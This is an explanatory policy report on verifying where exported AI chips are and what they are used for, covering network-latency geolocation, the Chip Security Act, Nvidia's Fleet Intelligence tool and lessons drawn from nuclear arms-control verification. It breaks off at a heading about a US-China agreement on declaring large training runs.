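GPS signals are too weak to reach chips inside a data centre, and they are easy to fake. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examined another way to find missing chips, which relies on how long a message takes to travel. It works like this:

1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
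2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, as in remote attestation, and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which identifies the chip.
4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, and the message has to go there and back. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, then

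distance ≤ 200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Mainland China is about 2,000 km from Kuala Lumpur. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 20 milliseconds is therefore not on the Chinese mainland. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,750 km away, would need at least 37 milliseconds.

Most errors make a chip seem farther away than it is, because cables rarely follow a straight line, network equipment adds delay, and the chip takes a moment to sign its reply. If these delays total 2 milliseconds, the chip will appear up to 200 km too far away. *Incentivizing Geographic Diversity for Decentralized Systems*, which applies the same principle to computers in general, notes that a device can be made to seem farther from the server than it is, but not closer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean a bad connection.

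The reply has to be much faster near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there could rule out China only if the reply arrived within 1.4 milliseconds. Replies to several servers narrow the area further, because the chip must be within range of all of them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to identify a country, but not to distinguish between two neighbouring data centres.

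The 1,000 km limit also applies only to signals sent through fibre. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km per second, so a cautious verifier would use a limit of 1,500 km for a 10-millisecond reply.

### What the reply leaves out

A valid reply shows that something holding the chip's key was within a certain distance at a certain moment, but not who is using the chip or for what. A chip in Malaysia would reply the same way whether a local hospital or a Chinese AI company was renting it.

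Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, which could let a different chip answer the location check. They propose recognising each chip by small differences in its hardware instead, and their prototype identified up to 100% of chips correctly in small-scale tests. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an adversary could also manipulate the network or take over a landmark server. More landmarks near high-risk countries would make this harder, as would a register of where each chip is supposed to be.

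The method also cannot locate chips that are still in boxes, because they cannot respond until they are installed and connected to a network. This is a serious gap, since investigators have found that smuggling typically happens in transit. A regulator could partly close it by setting a deadline for each chip's first response after delivery.

Some chips will stop responding because of faults rather than smuggling. In one study of 1,056 chips, the operator replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. At that rate, a stock of 100,000 would lose about 450 chips a year from faults alone. A handful of smuggled chips could easily go unnoticed among these, but if 10,000 stopped responding, the regulator would know that something was wrong. Grunewald told Transformer that smuggled shipments range from a handful of chips to about 10,000, and the largest are the ones that matter most for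 training a frontier model.

Timing replies is cheap compared with sending inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and that a network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For a million chips, the network would cost at most $12.50 per chip per year. In a September 2026 study for CSET, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared methods of locating chips and found that timing replies and physical inspections were the two best. A companion cost-benefit analysis found that timing replies was the more cost-effective. They concluded that the most effective system would probably combine timing with a small number of inspections. This seems sensible, because an inspector can find an extracted key or a fake server that the timing test would miss.

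### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would make some form of location check, now voluntary, a condition of selling advanced AI chips abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (ZDNet Korea, 2026).

The bill's House sponsor, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version in June for inclusion in the yearly defence bill. It would give the Secretary of Commerce one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism must reliably show whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern. The June text accepts several kinds:

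- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, if an American company or its subsidiary keeps continuous control of them
- timed replies to a trusted landmark server
- any other method that the Secretary finds convincing enough

An exporter might therefore satisfy the law with an attestation and no tracking. The condition about control limits this option mainly to companies such as an American cloud provider running its own data centre in Malaysia. Such a company has more to lose than a shell company, but it would still be reporting on its own compliance.

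The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and buyers, and could keep a record of each chip's location and current user. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* criticised the original bill for not specifying what would happen if users falsified their location signals. The June text partly addresses this by allowing the final rule to require companies to tell BIS when a check fails or when there are signs of tampering.

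Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's version requires "periodic" inspections instead of random ones. Rehman, who has no legal background, is right, because a company that knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it. The June text has the same wording, though the Commerce Department could still write surprise visits into its rules. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. The 2025 bill allowed only 180 days.

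The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Ten people could not inspect many data centres, so BIS would depend heavily on exporters, automatic checks and perhaps private auditors.

The Act is close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to include it in the final defence bill, Eastland reported for Bloomberg the next day. Congress had not yet passed that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland's sources said the Act had changed little.

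### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has meanwhile built software that could do part of what the Act requires. Customers install Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, on their servers to monitor their chips. It can verify where the chips are, and Nvidia told Reuters that it could identify the country. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the software runs on three generations of chips but can cryptographically verify the identity of only the newest two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

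On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. They would use it to prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

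The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as one very large data centre can hold. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to a company that refused. Voltgrid News also points out that Nvidia gave no total for the chips it has sold, so outsiders can't work out what share the tool covers.

Fleet Intelligence mainly helps honest customers show that they are honest, since a smuggler would presumably not install it. Korea JoongAng Daily, citing TechCrunch, reports that the software cannot identify smuggled chips on its own and sends no data directly to Nvidia. TecnoAndroid reports that the data goes to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. Both reports could be true if Nvidia hosts the service without looking at its customers' records. To find smuggled chips, BIS would need a list of everything Nvidia had shipped and would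 have to look for chips that no customer could account for.

### Is the technology untested?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster had nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

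Other evidence supports Foster. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and researchers have demonstrated a basic version of the timing test on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's own requirement for neoclouds also makes "infeasible" hard to defend. "Untested" is fairer, because nobody has yet shown that the method works across hundreds of thousands of chips while well-funded smugglers try to defeat it. But the Act doesn't require timed replies, so if they worked badly, the Commerce Department could fall back on audits and inventories, which are established and tested.

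The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues that even an imperfect check is a cheap deterrent, particularly for large data centres, where a smuggler would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips.

Security is a more serious concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the bill forbids backdoors. The June version is slightly weaker, providing that nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, a hardware change or anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's security. A short signed reply need not expose a customer's data, but any software that answers outside messages can have flaws, so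 independent experts should examine the software before millions of chips run it.

Foreign buyers may also worry that stricter rules will follow. The Act deals only with locating chips, but Foster plans to propose a bill next year that would require an advanced chip to check that it had a valid licence before it could operate. Chinese authorities have questioned whether Nvidia's chips are secure, and a government that fears losing access to its own data centres might turn to Huawei. In 2025 Transformer judged Huawei to be far behind in quality and scale, which limits this risk for now. The June text would let the Secretary waive the Act's requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too much and enough foreign chips were available that didn't have to meet them.

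### Checking the user and the use

Avellar and Grunewald compare ten methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. They rate how well each would detect violations and how much access it needs. The ratings are their own judgements and do not come from tests.

| Method | What it checks | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips through shipping documents | Location | Low | Not invasive |
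| On-site inspections | Location | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspections | Location | Medium | Relatively invasive, during set-up |
| Video tours that an auditor directs | Location | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random requests to return a chip | Location | High | Relatively invasive |
| Timed replies | Location | High | Not invasive |
| Stricter checks on customers | User | Medium | Not invasive |
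| Audits of those checks | User | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Use | Low | Not invasive |
| Audits of the computation that cloud companies supply | Use | Medium | Relatively invasive |

The paper discusses cost separately and doesn't score each method on it. On-site inspections are expensive and best kept for risky exports, while video is cheaper but easier to fake. The high rating for timed replies seems a little generous, because a well-equipped state might extract the chips' keys.

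Random return requests are the most unusual idea. BIS would pick serial numbers from a register and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office. If 2% of the registered chips had gone to China, 150 requests would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them:

1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95%

For an owner with 100,000 chips, 150 requests a year would be only a third of the number of chips it would normally replace because of faults. BIS could also lend replacements. But embassy staff would need secure storage and enough training to recognise a fake, and BIS would first have to build the register.

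No method for checking users or uses has a high rating. Stricter customer checks search company records for hidden owners before a sale, but they depend on the quality of those records and do not show what happens after the sale. Comparing a customer's declared use with its known business might expose a small biology laboratory that orders far too much computing power, but would probably miss a well-prepared front company.

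A Chinese company doesn't need to smuggle AI chips if it can rent them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes cloud access as a path of least resistance for companies that cannot buy the chips. Location checks would not detect this, because the rented chips stay where they are supposed to be.

Audits of cloud companies could address this by using billing records and logs to add up the computation each customer receives. A customer that rents 10,000 chips for 90 days could perform the 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in the earlier example. If it rented 2,000 chips from each of five companies, each company would see only 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The auditors would miss the total unless the companies shared information about their customers and the auditors could tell that the five accounts belonged to one customer.

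New US Commerce Department rules on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November 2026, and Nvidia says it will apply them worldwide. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill, would give the department clear authority over such rentals. The department said on 17 November that it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. That would reduce the number of chips to check but penalise honest buyers in those countries.

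### Rewards for informants

People inside a smuggling operation often know about violations that a landmark server cannot detect. The scheme in the Super Micro indictment allegedly involved several people, any of whom could have reported it. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the House, would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines the government collects because of their information. The bill would also require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and bar employers from punishing staff for lawfully reporting a violation.

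A reward of that size could tempt a warehouse manager or an accountant to come forward. Protection from dismissal is less useful to informants in Malaysia or China, where American employment law offers little help and they may risk more than their jobs. The reward also depends on the government collecting a fine, so an informant could lead investigators to 10,000 chips and receive nothing if the smuggler is a shell company that has already vanished. The bill would create a fund from export-control fines, and Congress could allow BIS to use it to pay a fixed reward for each diverted chip an informant helps to find.

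## Nuclear treaties and how far the comparison with AI holds

The United States can track exported chips under its own laws, but it can't inspect China's AI developers without China's consent. People who want an agreement on inspections often look to nuclear arms control, because rival states have let each other's inspectors into missile and bomber bases. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines this history in detail and reaches a cautiously hopeful conclusion about AI. The history justifies some of that hope, but several of the best nuclear checks depend on physical properties of uranium and plutonium that AI does not share.

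### How safeguards work

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) system for checking that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. In exchange, they get access to civilian nuclear technology (*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, 2026). The IAEA concentrates on uranium and plutonium because getting enough weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb. Both materials are fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

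Each state declares how much material it has and where. Inspectors then visit the declared sites, compare the buildings with their floor plans, count containers, weigh some of them and send small samples to a laboratory. The plant's accounts have to balance:

unexplained difference = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 180 kg and ends with 517 kg, then 3 kg is missing, which could be a measurement error. The IAEA judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a state would need for its first bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kg. This is harder at larger plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1%, the error could be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Accounting for compute in very large data centres has the same weakness.

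Inspectors also have to decide how closely to examine each container. If a store holds 1,000 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a thief who wants 8 kg could empty four cans or take a little from many.

| Amount taken from each affected can | Cans affected | Cans to check for a 95% chance of finding one | Check needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 4 | About 530 | Looking inside or tipping the can |
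| A tenth | 40 | About 70 | Weighing or a radiation detector |
| A hundredth | 400 | 6 | Laboratory analysis |

Nuclear inspectors can give many cans a quick look, measure fewer with instruments and send only a handful of samples to the laboratory. Choi and colleagues' method for checking training records works similarly. It applies a test that needs little compute to every stretch of training, and re-runs only a few stretches, which takes much more compute.

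Seals and cameras reduce the number of visits inspectors need to make. If a seal is intact and the camera footage shows that nobody touched the container, the last count is still valid.

The IAEA sets detection goals for time as well as quantity. Its rule, quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, is that inspectors should detect a diversion in about the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The goal is one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

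### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq belonged to the treaty and admitted inspectors, but it also ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to the ones the inspectors visited, and came close to making a bomb. The IAEA learned of this only in 1991, after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the Gulf War.

The inspectors had mostly done what their agreements required, which was to check the material Iraq had declared. Iraq could pass those checks while committing the violation elsewhere, just as a developer could pass checks on twelve compliant training runs while hiding a thirteenth that broke the rules.

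Baker lists several reasons why diplomats left such a large gap. They expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and they doubted that most states could build everything a weapons programme needs. They also had no good method for finding hidden plants and thought governments would refuse to let inspectors search their territory.

After 1991 the IAEA began using powers it had neglected, such as swabbing surfaces for traces of nuclear material. In 1997 it added the Additional Protocol, an agreement that each state must accept separately. States that accept it have to report related work, including uranium mining and centrifuge manufacturing. Inspectors can also ask to visit almost any location. At an undeclared site, they normally start with swabs and may use other methods only if the results do not resolve their questions.

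The IAEA still does not know everything states are doing. In 2024 it had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force with 182 states, 137 of which also had an Additional Protocol, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of those 137 states. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

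The IAEA also rarely finds secret sites by itself. Baker counts four states in which it investigated sites that proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities. Tips from intelligence agencies were the main prompt for the investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran. In Iraq, the UN had given inspectors extra powers after the war. But a tip from an American or Israeli spy agency does not persuade everyone. IAEA inspectors gave other governments evidence from a more neutral source when they took samples at three suspect locations in Iran and found particles of processed uranium.

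Declarations are useful even when false, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. Syria said it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as filtering acid.

Baker writes that no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a safeguarded facility, and that the strongest safeguards system, which includes the Additional Protocol, has had no known major failure. This record is encouraging, but few states have tested that system. Baker found only one, Iran, that appeared to be pursuing weapons while applying the Protocol. The record also leaves out any programmes that were never discovered.

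### Treaties between Washington and Moscow

The IAEA mostly checks states without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had to check each other, and for a long time they could not agree on how to do it.

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspecting the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, according to War on the Rocks, which argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept.

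A rough calculation shows what was at stake. Suppose the instruments left 70 events a year unexplained and inspectors chose among them at random:

| Secret tests among the 70 events | Chance of inspecting at least one, with 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10% |
| 5 | 20% | 42% |

Seven inspections would have been better, but inspectors could not have reliably caught a single test with either number. In practice they would have gone to the most suspicious events, which would have improved the odds. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. They eventually banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where inspections were needed.

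Better instruments have since solved much of the technical problem. An international network of about 300 sensors detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, but the treaty that would ban every test has still not come into force.

Satellites had a similar effect on missile talks. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded a few years later. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the difference to better satellite surveillance. SALT I relied entirely on national technical means, a state's own tools for watching another state. The Soviet Union had rejected inspections because it feared espionage.

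The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Verifying it required inspectors, because many of these missiles travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of. The United States had earlier proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet inspectors would be able to walk around its most sensitive factories.

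The final treaty let each side watch the exits of one missile factory on the other's territory. Up to 30 monitors lived nearby and guarded the perimeter without going inside. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a monitored gate, where the monitors could measure it and, if necessary, scan it. The American scanner could show whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway for data centres, which records what leaves without exposing what happens inside, uses much the same idea.

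The factory monitoring and other INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, mainly because of national technical means, although outsiders don't know how soon the United States noticed the testing.

New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two sides regularly exchanged data on the number and location of their weapons, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. This small number of inspections could be useful because the data was detailed. Russia reported a separate figure for each base, so American inspectors could prove its declaration wrong by finding one incorrect count at one base, whereas disproving a national total would have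 required knowing about many bases.

The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped the data exchanges, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Both governments said they were still observing the limits. For its last three years, then, the treaty relied on attestation and on what each side could learn from its own satellites and spies.

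New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. The United States wants the next treaty to include China, which refuses to accept limits. In November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026).

This ending is a warning for anyone designing AI verification. Russia could make the system collapse by refusing to admit American inspectors, even if they had never missed a violation. A government could just as easily order data centre operators to unplug a rival's monitoring equipment. The rival would at least notice at once, which is useful if the treaty sets out what happens next.

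### Checking a warhead without learning its design

New START inspectors had to count the warheads on a missile without seeing how they were built. The host opened the front of the missile and put a soft cover over the contents, so inspectors could count the shapes underneath.

An inspector cannot tell whether a covered shape is a real warhead or a dummy. That would matter under a treaty to dismantle warheads, because a state could hand over dummies and keep the real ones. One solution is to measure the object's radiation with an instrument that displays only a green or red light, but both sides then have to trust the computer inside it. The owner worries that it will store secrets, and the inspector worries that it will show green for any object.

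In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method that does not need a trusted computer. In simplified form:

1. The inspectors choose a reference warhead that they have good reason to think is real, for example one taken at random from a deployed missile.
2. The owner secretly loads two sets of neutron detectors with starting counts. If 300 neutrons should pass through a particular part of a real warhead, the detector for that spot starts at 700.
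3. The inspectors decide at random which set to place behind the reference warhead and which behind the object they are checking.
4. A beam of neutrons passes through both objects. If both are real, every detector ends at about 1,000.

The inspectors see the same number everywhere, so they learn nothing about the design. A dummy that let through 400 neutrons at that spot would produce a reading of 1,100. The owner could load one set of detectors to match the dummy, but there is a 50% chance that this set would be placed behind the real warhead and reveal the cheating. After ten repetitions with fresh detectors, the chance of cheating undetected is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%.

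This is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof. Researchers have tested it on blocks of metal, but no treaty has used it. The task is easier for AI verifiers because model files, unlike warheads, can be hashed, and comparing the hashes can show that two files are identical without revealing either.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Verification has gone much worse for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

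Disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls contributed to the failure. The technology made these disputes harder to settle. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, as War on the Rocks points out, and the building around it may contain valuable industrial processes unrelated to weapons. An inspector would need to look closely to tell the difference, and a drug company has good reason to object to that.

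*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) considers how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is built into ordinary industry. Missile silos are easy to identify as military and have no civilian role, whereas biotechnology is part of everyday business and its military uses are hard to distinguish. A large AI data centre is as visible from the outside as a silo, but what happens inside is closer to biotechnology, because the same chips can serve a bank and an army on the same day.

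### Why states refuse checks they would benefit from

Coe and Vaynman offer a general explanation for why arms control agreements are rare. The argument goes like this:

1. Weapons are expensive, so two rivals would both be better off with a deal that produced the same settlement without the spending.
2. Each would be tempted to cheat. The deal can last only if the other side is likely enough to detect cheating.
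3. Satellites and spies sometimes provide that likelihood by themselves. Otherwise the monitored state has to open up, for example by admitting inspectors.
4. Opening up also reveals other things, such as weak defences or the location of important targets.
5. Beyond a certain point, the rival would gain more by exploiting this information than by keeping to the deal. The monitored state will not open up that far.
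6. If detecting cheating takes more openness than the monitored state can safely allow, no deal is possible, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

Some invented numbers may help. Suppose cheating gains a state 4 units if nobody notices and costs it 6 if it is caught. With a probability p of detection, cheating pays on average when

4(1 − p) > 6p, that is, when p < 0.4

If satellites detect 20% of violations and each inspected base adds 10 percentage points, inspectors need access to two bases. If a more powerful weapon raises the gain from successful cheating to 9 units, the probability of detection has to reach 60%, and inspectors need access to four bases. If one of the two additional bases is the country's air defence headquarters, its government may well refuse access, and the deal would fail.

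The theory also implies that a deal would be possible, however tempting the weapon, if monitoring revealed only whether each side was complying. The two sides could then increase monitoring until neither would gain by cheating.

Coe and Vaynman support the argument with three sets of cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies could easily watch. They could not agree on limits for aircraft or armies, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stores were. The Cold War cases include the INF talks, which succeeded after both sides found a less revealing form of inspection.

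Their third case is Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein feared that inspections of his palaces and security service would help the United States overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. An AI developer that turns inspectors away could likewise be hiding a violation or a trade secret, and the verifier may not be able to tell which.

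These arms races are important cases because they account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off didn't necessarily cause all of that spending. Other problems would have remained without the trade-off. Germany and Japan abandoned the naval treaties after political changes at home, and New START ended amid disputes over Ukraine and China.

### Ways around the trade-off

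States can assign inspections to a neutral body that reports only whether a state has complied. The IAEA is the best example. In 1998 it reported finding no substantiated leak of confidential safeguards information since 1970. But a neutral body has to be secure as well as well-meaning, since the inspectors in Iraq from UNSCOM, a separate UN body, were also supposed to be neutral.

Better remote sensing reduces the need to let inspectors in, as it did for SALT I. It would help less with AI, because satellite images can't show what a data centre's chips are doing.

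A state's judgement of how dangerous inspections are can also change without any new technology. In the mid-1980s, Soviet leaders decided that their generals opposed INF inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence, which made inspections look embarrassing rather than dangerous. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues more broadly that uncertainty from domestic political change can make rivals more willing to agree.

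For AI, the most promising solution is equipment that separates the evidence of compliance from everything else. War on the Rocks calls this "filterability" and adds that the monitored state should be able to check what the equipment collected and kept. Enclaves, hashes and zero-knowledge proofs are attempts to provide filterability. If they worked well enough, they would greatly weaken Coe and Vaynman's fourth premise.

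According to the article, they are unlikely to work that well against a determined state. Even a series of bare "pass" results might reveal how often a laboratory trains new models, and a rival could combine them with satellite images, hiring records and electricity data. It could also store the results and analyse them later with better AI. This worry is reasonable, but it could be partly addressed if the equipment reported on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything had happened, because the timing would then reveal much less. However, with monthly reports, a violation could go unnoticed for a month.

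### Chips compared with uranium

Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying limits on large-scale training would be no worse than those already managed in nuclear arms control. In this comparison, chips play the role of uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) records the common objection that software, unlike nuclear material, is intangible, but large training runs need thousands of physical chips. In one respect, chips are easier to track than uranium, because a small number of factories make the most advanced chips, while uranium sources and nuclear facilities are more spread out. A verifier could therefore begin counting chips as they leave the factory.

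The comparison gets weaker once the chips are running. An inspector can confirm that plutonium has not gone into a bomb by checking that its can has stayed sealed, but a sealed chip is useless to its owner, so the verifier has to check chips while they work. Baker accepts that nuclear arms control offers no obvious model for checking software or hardware in use. An inspector who reaches an empty enrichment plant a year late may also still find uranium particles on the walls, but one who reaches an empty data centre will find very little, because chips leave no equivalent trace.

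It is also hard to say how many chips would be a significant quantity. If each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 8,000 chips for a year or 96,000 for a month. If better methods cut the computation needed for an equally capable model to a tenth, 800 chips could train one in a year. The IAEA has been able to keep its 8 kg figure for decades because the physics of plutonium does not change. An AI treaty would need a regularly revised number, and the parties could dispute each revision.

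An inventory can reveal that plutonium has been stolen, but not that a model has been copied, because the original is still there. Deleting a model in front of inspectors also proves little, unlike dismantling a bomb, because another copy may exist. Verifiers would therefore need to catch a banned training run before it finished. By the IAEA's reasoning about the timing of inspections, a 90-day run would need checks every few weeks, and a yearly inspection would be almost useless.

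Nuclear technology and AI both have civilian uses, and the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a weapon. But an inspector can take a sample of uranium and measure how enriched it is, while nobody has a comparable test for telling a dangerous model from a safe one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a proposal by Hickey, inspired by the INF Treaty, to make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. That might work for specialised military hardware, but it is hard to see how it would work for general-purpose models.

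Nuclear safeguards already cover many private companies, so the private ownership of AI developers is a smaller obstacle to verification than it may seem. Those nuclear companies and their governments raised objections that AI developers would recognise. Japan pressed for especially strict secrecy rules for inspectors, and other states feared that safeguards would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The nuclear powers eased that fear by volunteering to accept safeguards on their own commercial plants. The United States could similarly accept the same checks on American data centres that it wanted elsewhere. States also seem to resist monitoring most at the stage of production where they lead. The main uranium producers opposed safeguards on mining, and today's chipmaking countries might oppose inspections of chip factories.

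Baker also wrote in 2023 that governments negotiated nuclear treaties after seeing what the weapons could do, whereas many of the risks from AI were still speculative. Incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in have made some of those risks more concrete, though nothing has happened on the scale of Hiroshima or the Cuban Missile Crisis.

### Borrowing one tool at a time

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools. Krawec discusses three in detail and rates how feasible each would be.

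| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | A shared database of news, research papers, patents and shipping records on AI | High | Misses whatever never becomes public |
| Voluntary extra reports by states | Extra disclosures by developers, such as incident reports and test results | Medium | Developers choose what to disclose |
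| Itemised list of nuclear material | A confidential list of all the hardware in each data centre | Low | Covers only declared sites, and somebody has to check it |

The feasibility ratings are Krawec's, and the last column is a judgement about what each tool would prove. The easiest tools to introduce provide the weakest evidence. Because a public database needs nobody's permission, independent researchers could start one now, but a state with something to hide would have little to fear from it. It would still help reveal contradictions. IAEA analysts compare public information with what states declare and what inspectors find, and a verifier of AI rules could likewise compare a developer's declared number of chips with its published electricity contracts.

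Krawec rates hardware lists low because they would need an international body with the power to demand them. National governments may be able to compile them sooner. The Chip Security Act would allow a register of exported chips, which could supply a large part of such a list. China would probably not accept an American register as neutral evidence, but if each country kept its own, negotiators could at least compare the two.

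### The preparations Baker asked for

Baker's optimism depends partly on developing secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. That work is under way, but Ansari's ratings show that it is far from finished.

The other is to set up a limited verification system early, with powers that can grow. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. During the 1960s they expanded to cover all of a state's declared facilities, and after Iraq they began to cover undeclared ones. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for the long-range missiles that mattered most.

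This is good advice, but the nuclear safeguards system adapted slowly. The IAEA could adopt some improvements, such as new inspection technology, by majority vote. The wider inspection rights in the Additional Protocol needed each state's consent, and in 2024, 27 years after the Protocol was introduced, 45 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements still didn't have one in force. An AI treaty that needed fresh ratification for every new type of chip or training method would quickly go out of date. Its drafters would do better to let a technical body change the thresholds and methods by vote, and to require ratification only for new rights of access. Governments would probably resist giving up that much control, especially over a threshold that decides which of their training runs a rival can inspect.

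## A US-China agreement to declare large training runs

The United States and China have no AI treaty, but in 2026 their governments started talks on AI and promised to warn each other about serious incidents. An agreement to declare large training runs in advance would go further, because each side would have to disclose its training plans as well as serious incidents.

### What the two governments have agreed

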